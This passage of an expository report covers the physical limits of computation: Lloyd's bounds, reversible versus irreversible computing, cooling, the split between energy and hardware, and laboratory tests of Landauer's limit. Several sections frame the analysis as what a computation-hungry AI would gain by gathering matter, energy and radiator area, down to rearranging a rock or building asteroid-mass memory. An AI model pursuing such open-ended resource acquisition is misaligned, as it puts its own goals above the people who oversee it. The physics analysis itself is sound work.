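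The ultimate laptop would also have trouble getting rid of its errors. Lloyd supposes that it radiates them away at its own temperature, which could remove 7 × 10⁴² bits per second per square metre of surface. He finds that a ten-centimetre cube radiating from one face would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Counting all six faces raises the limit to about one in a billion. The six faces would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would use up the machine's mass in about a fifth of a nanosecond unless something replaced the energy as fast as it left. Lloyd takes this as a sign that a real computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

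Lloyd also considered a kilogram of matter that stays as atoms. If each nucleus stored one bit and the atoms' natural electrical interactions did the logic, the kilogram could hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The speed is lower because E in the theorem counts only energy above the lowest level the machine can reach, and a machine that keeps its atoms intact can't use the energy in their mass. Giving each of 10²⁵ atoms one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of a chemical bond) takes 1.6 million joules. Multiplying that by 4/h gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which matches his figure.

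At the other extreme, Lloyd imagined squeezing the kilogram into a black hole about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across. It would run as fast as the plasma but store far fewer bits, and every bit could communicate with every other in about the time one bit takes to flip. It would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and some 10³² operations, and the answer would have to come out in its radiation. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that errors would overwhelm its memory unless, for one kilogram, they occurred in fewer than about one in 10¹⁵ operations. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could program such a machine or decode its output.

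| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second | Average time for a bit to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary atoms | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| Plasma filling a litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| A black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds |

### Energy held and energy spent

These speed limits depend on the energy a machine holds, which computing doesn't use up. A pendulum with a bigger swing holds more energy and moves faster, but it need lose only a little of that energy to friction on each pass. Similarly, a reversible computer can take the energy for an operation from a battery and put it back afterwards. The Landauer limit applies instead to the energy that leaves the machine as heat.

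| | Energy held | Energy spent on erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Operations per second | Total bits erased |
| Most that one joule allows | 3 × 10³³ operations per second in a long computation | 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 kelvins |
| Effect of colder surroundings | The limit stays the same | The limit rises |
| Where the energy goes | It stays in the machine | It leaves as heat |

*On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* (Frank, 2005) suggests treating a system's energy as exactly the rate of its physical computing, whether or not that computing is useful. By this measure, a rock is always changing state rapidly but doing nothing useful, so an AI that wanted to compute with the rock would want to rearrange its matter.

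Matter is therefore valuable even to an AI whose computer dissipates nothing. Two kilograms can hold twice as many bits as one and perform twice as many operations per second. If the AI cares only about its total number of operations, it can make up for a small mass by running for longer, because the maximum total is proportional to energy multiplied by time. Running for longer doesn't add memory, though, so a task that needs 10³⁰ bits at once needs enough matter to store them.

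More matter can also reduce the energy a computation uses. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, studied reversible computers in thermal contact with their surroundings, which must keep correcting the resulting errors. Her bound on their speed is proportional to the square root of the product of the energy they hold and the rate at which they produce entropy. Doubling the size of the machine while keeping its total speed the same can therefore halve the heat it produces, because each part runs at half the speed.

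### Does the theorem limit computation?

Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how soon a system can reach a state distinguishable from its current one. Lloyd counts each such change as an operation, which suits ordinary logic, where changing a 0 to a 1 always produces a distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that a quantum computer doesn't have to reach a distinguishable state at each step.

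Jordan's machine has a counter that tracks its place in the program. Because the counter is a quantum object, it can be spread over many positions at once, like a wave. For a program of G gates, Jordan adds about G dummy steps before the program and about G after it. The wave is roughly G steps wide. It begins entirely on the first set of dummy steps, before any gate has acted, then moves to the last set, where every gate has acted. At each moment it overlaps almost completely with where it was just before, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. The time at which each gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their timings are correlated.

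A wide wave needs little energy, and in Jordan's design the number of gates per second for each joule the machine holds grows in proportion to G. He concludes that energy alone can't limit the speed of computation. But the lowest-energy version runs more slowly as the program gets longer unless the forces between its parts get stronger. Jordan left open whether a limit on those forces would bring back a limit on speed, and he knew of no proof that such a machine could correct its errors. The machine's counter also needs about one qubit, or quantum bit, for every step, so a program with a trillion gates would need trillions of them. He found a way to use fewer, but it requires more qubits to interact at once.

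Jordan doubted that physics allows unlimited speed and suggested that how tightly qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel might set the limit. If neighbouring qubits were 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, light would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to pass between them. Each pair could then interact at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ times per second, regardless of its energy.

Others have supported Jordan's main point. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gave a simpler example that uses states which are not fully distinguishable. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) likewise states that a realistic limit needs assumptions about information density and signal speed as well as energy. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) raises the opposite problem, that a useful computer may never reach the theoretical speed because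 it needs far more structure than a system that merely runs through distinguishable states. In 2025, Reilly and Lloyd still treated the theorem as a limit on logical operations and did not discuss Jordan's construction.

The theorem is not in doubt, and Lloyd's ceiling holds for any machine that reaches a new distinguishable state at each step, as ordinary logic does even when it is reversible. An AI that built something like Jordan's machine might get past the ceiling, but it would need a great many qubits, so it would probably still want matter. Jordan's argument also does not affect the limits on memory.

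### When these limits would matter

Heat usually limits a computer long before it reaches these ceilings. If an AI can remove a kilowatt of heat at 300 kelvins from the one-kilogram computer made of ordinary atoms, the Landauer limit allows it to erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second, it could therefore erase at most one bit per 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, including bits erased in error correction. Erasing a bit at every operation would produce 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Earley (2020) finds in *Engines of Parsimony* that the quantum limit is stricter than the heat limit only for extremely small machines, typically less than a nanometre across, because the quantum limit grows with volume while heat has to leave through the surface.

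Goals that need a lot of memory are an exception, because stored data need almost no energy if the storage is stable. For example, an AI might want to keep complete records of many simulated minds. At one bit per nucleus, 10⁴⁰ bits would take 10¹⁵ kilograms of matter, about the mass of an asteroid ten kilometres across. More power wouldn't reduce that mass, though better compression might. The AI would also need many connections to its memory, since reading even 10²³ bits over one connection at a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

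A fast serial process, in which each step needs the result of the one before, could also reach a speed limit before it overheated. At 300 kelvins, erasing one bit per step at 10¹⁵ steps per second can produce as little as three millionths of a watt of heat. But by Margolus and Levitin's theorem, a gate that passes through a long sequence of distinguishable states at that rate must hold at least about two electronvolts of energy. Running the gate much faster would take more energy than chemical bonds can easily withstand, so ordinary atoms would be a poor material.

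Gravity may set a final limit on the speed of serial computation. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that no serial processor can exceed about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever its mass. *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle* derives a related bound for simple computers, in which the number of bits multiplied by the square of the processing frequency can't exceed about 10⁸⁶ per second squared. Quadrupling the memory would therefore halve the highest possible frequency. Both results are rough estimates, since physicists have no complete theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. But even well below those speeds, an AI running one long serial calculation would do best with a small, dense machine, because signals take longer to cross a larger one. Matter beyond what that machine needed wouldn't make the calculation finish sooner.

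## How much computation extra power, surface and mass would buy

Most of what a computation-hungry AI might want to do, such as searching for proofs or running separate minds, could run on many processors at once. For these tasks, the AI would care about the total number of operations per second. That total depends on power and cooling in an irreversible computer, but in a reversible one it depends as much on matter as on power.

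### Power and cooling for an irreversible computer

Take the best irreversible computer physics allows, which erases one random bit per operation and gives off exactly the Landauer limit each time. If it sheds its heat into a bath at temperature T, then P watts of power support

rate = P/(kT ln 2)

operations per second, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ per watt at 300 kelvins. Doubling the power doubles the rate. Once the machine has enough hardware to use all its power, another kilogram can add memory but not speed.

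In empty space, far from any star, the machine has to radiate its heat, and the temperature depends on how much heat there is. A black surface of area A at temperature T radiates σAT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. The radiator warms up until it sheds all the power, which happens at T = (P/σA)^(1/4). Substituting this into the first formula gives

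rate = P^(3/4) (σA)^(1/4) / (k ln 2).

Doubling the power now multiplies the rate by only 1.68, because the radiator gets hotter and each erasure then takes more energy. Doubling the radiator area multiplies the rate by 1.19, and doubling both power and area doubles it.

| Radiator temperature | Watts shed per square metre | Bits erased per second per square metre | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
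| 30 kelvins | 0.046 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 kelvins | 5.7 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 300 kelvins | 459 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 kelvins | 56,700 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

Making a radiator ten times hotter lets each square metre support a thousand times as many bit erasures per second, but each joule then erases only a tenth as many bits. An AI would therefore run hotter if it were short of radiator surface than if it were short of energy. Refrigerating the computer below the radiator's temperature wouldn't avoid this tradeoff, because even an ideal refrigerator uses all the work that the colder erasures save.

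The best temperature depends on how hard power is to obtain relative to radiators. If the AI has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them, the exponents in the formula imply that it should put three quarters into power and one quarter into radiators. Suppose a square metre of radiator takes as much effort to build as a 153-watt power supply. The AI should then build 459 watts of supply for each square metre, which keeps the radiator at 300 kelvins. If radiators took one ten-thousandth as much effort to build, the best temperature would fall to 30 kelvins.

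Extra area stops helping near 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the background radiation, because the radiator then absorbs almost as much as it emits. Cooling from 300 kelvins to 3 would give a hundred times as many operations for the same power but require about 300 million times the area.

### More hardware at a slower speed

A reversible computer erases very little, so most of its energy goes to friction-like losses, which shrink when it runs slowly. Suppose each kilogram of hardware makes f steps per second and each step loses qf joules, where q is a constant for that kind of hardware. Then M kilograms make Mf steps per second and use qMf² watts. Eliminating f gives

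rate = √(PM/q).

Doubling either the power or the mass multiplies the rate of computation by 1.41, and doubling both doubles the rate. An AI that needs only a certain rate can use extra mass to save energy, since ten times the mass can maintain the same rate with a tenth of the power.

AI workloads suit this approach because many chips can work on them in parallel (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Chips that run slowly enough might also need less cooling.

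Time can substitute for mass in the same way. If the machine spreads a store of E joules evenly over t seconds, it makes a total of √(EMt/q) steps. Taking four times as long therefore doubles the total, with no extra matter or energy.

### Why no machine can do better

Frank (1999), in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, showed that a reversible machine of diameter D can outpace an irreversible one of the same size by a factor that grows as √D. His result did not rule out a better design, but Earley later proved that none exists. Her speed limit grows as the square root of the product of heat output and mass, and it holds for any computer, quantum or classical.

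Her quantum proof starts from the fact that no machine can be completely isolated from heat, so every machine has to keep checking for errors and correcting them. The chance of an error grows at first with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the number of errors per second (the quantum Zeno effect). But each check is a change of state, so Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how often a machine with a given energy can check. For a fixed rate of checking, doubling the energy used for computing doubles the speed but quadruples the entropy that errors produce. The speed can therefore grow only as the square root of the heat the machine sheds. It also grows as the square root of the energy available for checking, which is proportional to mass.

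If noise acts so fast that frequent checks don't help, a quantum machine of this kind scales no better than an irreversible one. For classical machines, Earley calculates how much energy moving parts in general lose by colliding with their surroundings. Heavy, slow parts do best. The power they lose to drag grows with the square of their speed, which leads to the same square root.

She also describes a type of machine that reaches this scaling. It consists of many tiny Brownian computers, such as molecules in water, and fuel molecules like the ATP that powers living cells give them their weak push forwards. Let G be the number of steps per second in both directions together, and let b be the fraction by which forward steps exceed backward ones. Earley calls b the bias. The net rate is bG. When b is small, the machine gives off about 2kTb²G watts of heat. Eliminating b gives

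rate = √(PG/2kT),

and since G is proportional to the number of units, this is the same law as before.

The proof is less secure than the Landauer limit because it relies on a model of how noise acts on a machine. Earley discusses a possible exception that Subhash Pidaparthi and Craig Lent studied. In a perfectly isolated quantum system, the energy lost in switching a bit falls exponentially as the switching slows down, much faster than the steady decline assumed above. But when they let the system exchange heat with its surroundings, the steady decline returned. Earley thinks any exception covers at most a narrow range of conditions.

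The formula for the molecular machine gives a higher rate at lower temperatures. If a radiator in empty space cools the machine, its rate is proportional to M^(1/2) P^(3/8) A^(1/8). This assumes the units step back and forth equally often at any temperature. Real molecules slow down as they cool, so the formula probably overstates the value of a large radiator. The table compares the four cases.

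| Doubling | Irreversible, with a bath | Irreversible, with a radiator | Reversible, with a bath | Reversible, with a radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | × 2 | × 1.68 | × 1.41 | × 1.30 |
| Radiator area | no radiator | × 1.19 | no radiator | × 1.09 |
| Mass | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| All of them | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |

### Compact machines of different sizes

An AI might want its computer in one compact body so that signals travel shorter distances. The computer's size then determines both its mass and its cooling. Earley assumes that each square metre of surface can remove heat only up to a fixed rate. Fins don't help a very large machine, because their heat still has to cross the surface that encloses them all. A sphere with ten times the radius has 100 times the surface and 1,000 times the volume. Under Earley's assumption, an irreversible computer that fills it runs 100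 times as fast, and a reversible one runs √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, times as fast.

Earley gives the example of a sphere one metre in radius, full of computing particles 10 nanometres across that each take one random step per second. The surface gives off 500 watts per square metre, roughly what a black surface radiates at room temperature. She finds that the bias can then be about 0.4. The table extends her example to larger spheres and compares each with an irreversible machine that gives off the same heat at 300 kelvins and erases one bit per operation.

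| Radius | Irreversible operations per second | Reversible steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 metres | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 metres | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 kilometre | 2.2 × 10³⁰ | 5.6 × 10³¹ |

The reversible machine overtakes the irreversible one at a radius of about a metre and a half. At one kilometre it is 26 times as fast, and each step uses about 4% of the Landauer limit. If the irreversible machine used the same particles, each performing one operation per second, a surface layer 17 centimetres thick would use all the available cooling, and everything beneath it could only store data.

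This comparison counts a reversible step as equal to an irreversible operation, but converting a program to run reversibly usually adds steps. The advantage of reversible computing grows only as the square root of the machine's radius, so if conversion multiplied the number of steps by ten, the crossover would move to a radius of about 150 metres. Reversible computing is therefore more attractive for large machines than for small ones, at least with hardware this slow.

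Correcting errors could cancel the advantage, because radioactive decay and thermal damage cause faults throughout the volume, while heat leaves only through the surface. Noise from outside also enters through the surface, so the work of correcting it grows no faster than the cooling. The one-kilometre sphere contains about 4 × 10³³ particles, and its surface can remove the heat from erasing 2.2 × 10³⁰ bits per second. If each particle developed a fault every half hour on average, erasing even one bit per fault would use all the cooling. A sphere ten times as wide would need particles that went ten times as long between faults. Earley concludes that internal faults eventually make surface area the limit again, though a reversible machine can keep its advantage up to a very large size if its parts are reliable enough.

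An AI that could tolerate slow signals between its parts could avoid the surface problem by building many separate machines, each with its own radiator. Ten identical machines, far enough apart not to heat one another, can together do ten times as much computation per second as one. The AI's total computation rate would then grow in proportion to its resources, as the last row of the earlier table implies, until it ran short of one of those resources.

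### When gravity matters

A ball as dense as water would become a black hole if its radius reached about 4 × 10¹¹ metres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Its mass would then be about 130 million times the Sun's, so an AI with the matter of one planetary system would never reach this limit.

Beyond that radius, a machine has to be less dense on average, because the mass it can hold without collapsing grows only in proportion to its radius. Its surface still grows with the square of the radius, so under the square-root law the reversible rate grows as the radius to the power 3/2. A machine ten times as wide therefore runs about 32 times as fast. If the machine is large enough to cool all its matter at full speed, the quantum speed limit sets the rate, which then grows only in proportion to the radius. According to Earley, irreversible machines become as fast as reversible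 ones only at around the size of the visible universe.

Gravity also slows time inside a massive object as seen from far away. To a distant user, a solid ball on the verge of collapse would seem to compute at 17% of its normal speed, while a thin hollow shell would run at a third. Earley therefore finds that the best design at these sizes is a shell. Engineers would probably have to abandon solid balls at much smaller sizes, because few computers would work even at the pressure in the centre of the Earth, which is more than three million atmospheres.

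### The cost of communication

All these rates assume that each unit works alone. In the second part of her study, Earley finds that a large reversible machine slows down much more when its units have to exchange results.

She compares two units to two wagons on crossing railway tracks. Each wagon controls the other's barrier, so both must be at the crossing before either can pass. The wagons roll back and forth at random, with only a slight forward bias b. If one arrives early, it will probably roll back before the other arrives. At any moment, the chance that a given wagon is at the crossing is roughly proportional to b, so the chance that both are there is roughly proportional to b².

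An ordinary computer avoids this by making the first unit wait. But waiting is irreversible, because a unit that stays put without recording how long it has waited loses information. Holding it there would take free energy, and each unit in a large reversible machine gets very little.

If each unit takes λ random steps per second, it needs 1/(bλ) seconds on average to make one step of net progress, and two units need about 1/(b²λ) seconds to meet. Earley derived upper and lower bounds on the meeting time and checked them with simulations of several quadrillion steps. Meetings of three or more units at once take even longer, so it is better to arrange a series of meetings between pairs.

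In the one-kilometre sphere, b is about 0.013, so a unit working alone advances one step every 74 seconds. A meeting takes most of an hour. In a sphere with a radius of 1,000 kilometres, a step would take about 40 minutes and a meeting about a month. Units that stepped faster would make more progress alone but wouldn't meet any sooner, because a meeting takes roughly as long as it takes a unit's share of the power to supply the free energy for erasing one bit. If every step required a meeting, the machine's total rate would grow only with its surface area, and it would lose most of the benefit of reversibility.

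Earley suggests giving about half the power to a small group of units that are allowed to communicate. These units could then communicate about as quickly as the others take ordinary steps. In the one-kilometre sphere, the group could contain roughly one unit in a hundred. A quantum machine that constantly checks itself can instead put nearly all its speed into one serial process and switch between tasks, as a single processor does when it runs several programs. The same machine could also do urgent work in a thin irreversible layer at its surface and slow, independent work in its interior.

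Earley's doctoral thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), found a similar penalty when units share resources. She concluded that carefully designed reversible machines can still keep some of their advantage over irreversible ones. How much an AI could keep would depend on its goals. Thousands of separate proof searches need to exchange results only when one succeeds, and simulated minds that seldom meet would benefit nearly as much. A weather simulation would gain much less from a large, slow machine, because it has to pass data between neighbouring regions at every step.

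### Dividing a budget between energy and matter

If an AI has a fixed budget for power and reversible hardware, it computes fastest when it spends equal amounts on each, because its rate of computation depends on the product of the two. Spending 80% on hardware and 20% on power still gives 80% of the best possible rate, but a 99-to-1 split gives only 20%.

The economist Robin Hanson reached the same result by looking for the cheapest operation. His book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulated human minds, and Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, considers how to run and cool cities full of computers. Let h be the cost of keeping a kilogram of hardware for a year and e the cost of supplying and cooling one watt for a year. At a speed of f steps per second per kilogram, the yearly cost for each step per second is

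h/f + eqf.

The hardware cost per operation rises as the computer runs slower, while the cost of energy and cooling rises as it runs faster. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal. If hardware becomes a hundred times cheaper, the best speed and the total cost per operation both fall to a tenth of what they were. But in an irreversible computer at the Landauer limit, cheaper hardware eventually stops helping because every operation still needs the same energy.

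In empty space, the exponents for the molecular machine imply that the AI would spend half its budget on hardware, three eighths on power and one eighth on radiators. Power and radiators together make up the half that Hanson assigns to energy.

Hanson is more optimistic than Earley about cooling large machines. He describes branching pipes that carry cool fluid to every part of a city. The share of the city's volume that these pipes take up grows only as the logarithm of the city's size, so he doubts that cooling would limit the size of cities that have plenty of cool air or water nearby. But if each cubic metre keeps producing the same heat as the city grows, the total heat grows faster than the city's surface area. The fluid would have to cross that surface faster and faster, and Earley's limit would apply once it could go no faster. The planet would also have to radiate the heat into space.

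The AI would spend equally on energy and matter, but the physical amounts it bought would depend on their prices. If power became a hundred times cheaper, it would still spend half its budget on power, buy a hundred times as much, and compute ten times as fast. It might therefore use a great deal of energy near a bright star, even with excellent reversible hardware. Far from one, it would probably use more matter and run slowly.

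Repairs limit how far it could take the slow option. If each kilogram needs u watts for upkeep, a machine of mass M running at a given rate uses

q × rate²/M + uM

watts. Adding mass lowers the first term but raises the second, and total power is lowest when the two are equal. Past that point, another kilogram makes the machine use more energy. At the best mass, each operation takes 2√(qu) joules, so the machine can run faster at that efficiency only if both its power and its mass grow in proportion.

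Within these limits, reversibility makes extra matter much more useful, and extra energy remains useful too. At the density of water, the one-kilometre sphere has a mass of about 4 × 10¹² kilograms. Another kilogram of the same hardware would add about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps per second, whereas it would add nothing to the speed of an irreversible machine already using all its power. Another watt, if the machine could shed the heat, would add 4.5 × 10²¹ steps per second, about 13 times what it would add to the irreversible machine. An AI that needed only a fixed amount of computation could use reversible hardware to reduce its energy use. But one that always wanted more computation would get more from each additional watt than it would with irreversible hardware, and would also have a reason to gather matter.

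## Laboratory measurements of the energy cost of a bit

The Landauer limit went untested for fifty years because the heat from erasing one bit at room temperature is too small for a thermometer to detect. Since 2012 physicists have measured that heat indirectly, mostly by tracking how a small object moves under known forces and calculating the heat from its motion. Slow erasures come very close to the limit, and faster ones take more energy, as expected if the losses behave like friction.

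### The first erasure experiments

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a full account of the first test, which their group in Lyon had published in 2012. Their bit was a silica bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped back and forth 10,000 times per second between two spots about a micrometre apart, trapping the bead at one of them. The left spot stood for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power, the bead would have taken about 50 minutes on average to move to the other spot by itself.

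To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until a hop took only about ten seconds. They then moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left with steadily growing force, and turned the laser back up. The bead nearly always ended on the left, wherever it had started. They filmed the bead, calculated the heat from its speed and the drag, and repeated each version a few hundred times. As the erasures got slower, the average heat levelled off at 0.72 kT. The limit is 0.69 kT, and their measurements were uncertain by about 0.15 kT.

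Some individual erasures gave off less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because water molecules happened to push the bead in the direction the erasure required. The limit applies to the average heat per erasure, so these chance exceptions don't help an AI that erases billions of bits.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely in 2014 with a feedback trap, which tracks a particle and applies forces that imitate two wells. Slow erasures again needed about kT ln 2 of work. In a control experiment, moving the particle in similar ways without losing a bit took almost no work. Reversible computing depends on this result, which an earlier test with electric charge also supports. According to Frank's review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), moving charge through a resistor can dissipate much less than kT ln 2 if no known information is erased.

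In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and Dhuey (2014) used bits closer to those in real computer memory. Each was a tiny, flat magnet that could point in either of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions and a second chose the final one. The energy lost was within two standard deviations of the limit. In 2018 Gaudenzi and colleagues also reached the limit with a crystal of molecular magnets, which can switch much faster than a bead can cross a trap.

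The kT ln 2 limit assumes that a bit's two states are equivalent. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with an asymmetric bit, in which erasure could take less work. If the particle that stores the bit ends in the larger of two wells, its exact position becomes more uncertain, which offsets some of the entropy the bit loses.

### Why faster erasure takes more energy

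Water resists a moving bead with a force proportional to the bead's speed. If the bead has to cover the same distance in half the time, it moves twice as fast and loses twice as much energy to drag. The average work for an erasure that takes a time τ is therefore

work = kT ln 2 + kT × B/τ,

where B is a constant for that device. Bérut and colleagues found that B was about 8 seconds for their bead.

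Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, erased bits using a microscopic cantilever in air, a beam fixed at one end that vibrates about 1,100 times per second. Electronics pull it towards one of two positions a few nanometres either side of the middle. For slow erasures, they fitted B at about 4 milliseconds, roughly 2,000 times less than for the bead. The table uses both fits to calculate how long an erasure must take. The longer times for the bead exceed the 40 seconds that the Lyon group tested.

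| Average work | Bead in water | Cantilever in air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the limit | 12 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| 1.1 times the limit | 2 minutes | 56 milliseconds |
| 1.01 times the limit | 20 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

As with reversible hardware, an AI could reduce this waste by running more devices more slowly, but every erasure would still take at least kT ln 2 of energy.

The energy used also depends on how the device moves. In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used a laser trap whose shape they could change almost at will to move a bead half a micrometre across. Their method comes from an eighteenth-century problem about how to move a pile of sand with the least effort, with the spread of the bead's possible positions in place of the sand. The best method moves each part of that spread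 at a constant speed and keeps the parts in order. In a simpler test, they followed the same path but changed speed partway, which wasted more energy because drag losses per second grow with the square of the speed. When they erased bits by the best method, the work matched the theoretical minimum for the time allowed, within experimental error.

The formula stops working for very fast erasures. The cantilever takes about two milliseconds to exchange heat with the air, so during a faster erasure the heat stays in the beam, which warms up and may jump back to the wrong side. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to find better sequences of forces, then tried them on the real beam. These sequences failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time at speeds where a simple sequence failed completely. For an erasure lasting one vibration, or 0.9 milliseconds, they estimated from theory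 that the least possible work is about three times the Landauer limit, and the results came fairly close to that estimate.

### Energy, time and accuracy

Erasing a bit less reliably also takes less energy. In one of the Lyon group's slowest runs, the push on the bead was so weak that it worked only about 80% of the time. The average heat was 0.26 kT, well below kT ln 2. The bead's final position was still uncertain, so the procedure removed only 0.28 bits of entropy, which takes at least 0.19 kT. An AI wouldn't gain much from such erasures, because it would still have to deal with the remaining entropy. Oikawa and colleagues deliberately varied the accuracy and reached the theoretical bound on the tradeoff between energy, speed and accuracy.

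Even the Lyon group's more forceful erasures left the bead on the correct side only about 95% of the time, because it could escape while the laser was returning to full power. Simulations by their collaborators suggested that a higher barrier would raise this to about 99%. A 99% success rate is good enough to test the limit but far too low for a processor that performs trillions of operations.

Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, derived a related bound for thermodynamic computers, which use random thermal motion to do part of the calculation. Such a machine changes the forces on its parts so that their random motion encodes the answer, then takes readings and averages them. If W is the wasted energy, t the total time and r the fraction of that time spent on readings, then

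W × t × (1 − r) ≥ a constant,

where the constant depends on the problem, the temperature and the friction. Suppose the machine spends 90% of its time on readings instead of 50%. The average becomes more accurate, but the machine has only a fifth as long to change the forces, so the minimum waste is five times as high. There is also a catch, because finding the most efficient sequence of forces requires knowing the answer in advance. Rolandi and colleagues designed sequences that come close without this knowledge.

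### A superconducting memory bit

In October 2026, Fridman, Keren and colleagues reported a much smaller and faster kind of bit in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and a magnetic field can pass through it in thin threads, each surrounded by a circulating current called a vortex. In a niobium film 55 nanometres thick, held at 4.2 kelvins, they found places where a vortex could settle in either of two nearby spots. They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked its movements to within less than a nanometre, using a magnetic sensor on the tip of a needle. They calculated the work done in each cycle from the lag between the push and the movement.

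Some of these cycles used about four times the Landauer limit. A cycle differs from an erasure because it moves the vortex across and back, and the vortex always starts on the wrong side, whereas a random bit is already in the right place half the time. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure a thousand times, with parameters fitted to their measurements, and found that it used about five times the limit at 150,000 operations per second. They estimate that the bit could run at 250 million operations per second using about ten times the limit per operation.

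When they drove the vortex slowly, the measured work per cycle fell below the limit. At that speed, the vortex had time to hop at random between the two spots and become a random bit again during each cycle. As it did, it took back the heat it had given off when the current pushed it to one side, as the theory predicts for random bits.

The same random hopping makes the most efficient vortex bits poor memories. One of them hopped about 7,000 times per second when left alone, so it would lose its data in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. Another pair of spots had a barrier high enough to hold a bit practically for ever, but each cycle took about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A quarter of that, the energy per erasure, is nearly 200 times the limit. An AI could use the unstable kind for brief intermediate results, but it would need more stable bits for long-term storage.

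### Cooling the bit and cooling the surroundings

The Landauer limit is lower at 4.2 kelvins than at room temperature, but a machine on Earth needs a refrigerator to stay that cold. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least 300/T − 1 joules of work to pump one joule of heat from temperature T up to 300 kelvins. This minimum is 74 joules at 4 kelvins and about 70 at 4.2. The table applies this formula to the vortex bit at 150,000 operations per second.

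| | Joules per erased bit |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvins | 4.0 × 10⁻²³ |
| Vortex bit alone | 2.0 × 10⁻²² |
| Vortex bit with an ideal refrigerator | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Vortex bit with a refrigerator using four times the ideal work | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

A bit that uses five times the limit at 4.2 kelvins uses five times the limit at 300 kelvins when the energy for an ideal refrigerator is included, and any real refrigerator uses more. In *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, a press report on the experiment, Amir (2026) noted that refrigeration greatly reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. Even an ideal refrigerator would cut it to about 14,000-fold. That would still be a large advantage, but the comparison is between a single bit and a complete technology.

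Artificial cooling doesn't help because the erased entropy still has to end up in the warm surroundings, so their temperature sets the minimum. If the surroundings are already cold, the heat flows out without a refrigerator. In deep space, the vortex bit would need only the 2.0 × 10⁻²² joules in the second row. However, a radiator at 4.2 kelvins, facing background radiation at 2.7 kelvins, needs about 69,000 square metres to get rid of one watt.

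*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026) shows how easy it is to miss part of the energy used to erase a bit. The experiment used a cantilever like the one described above, but the electronics switched it between its two positions slightly late. Each late switch took some energy out of the cantilever's motion, so it behaved as if it were colder than the room. Erasing a bit then took only 78% of the Landauer limit at room temperature.

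The second law still held, because the electronics had to store which side the beam had come from. Dago and Bellon explain this with an extreme case in which the switching is so late that the beam never leaves its original side. Erasing the beam's bit would then take no work, but the electronics would still hold a record of it, and erasing that record would take exactly kT ln 2.

### From one bit to a processor

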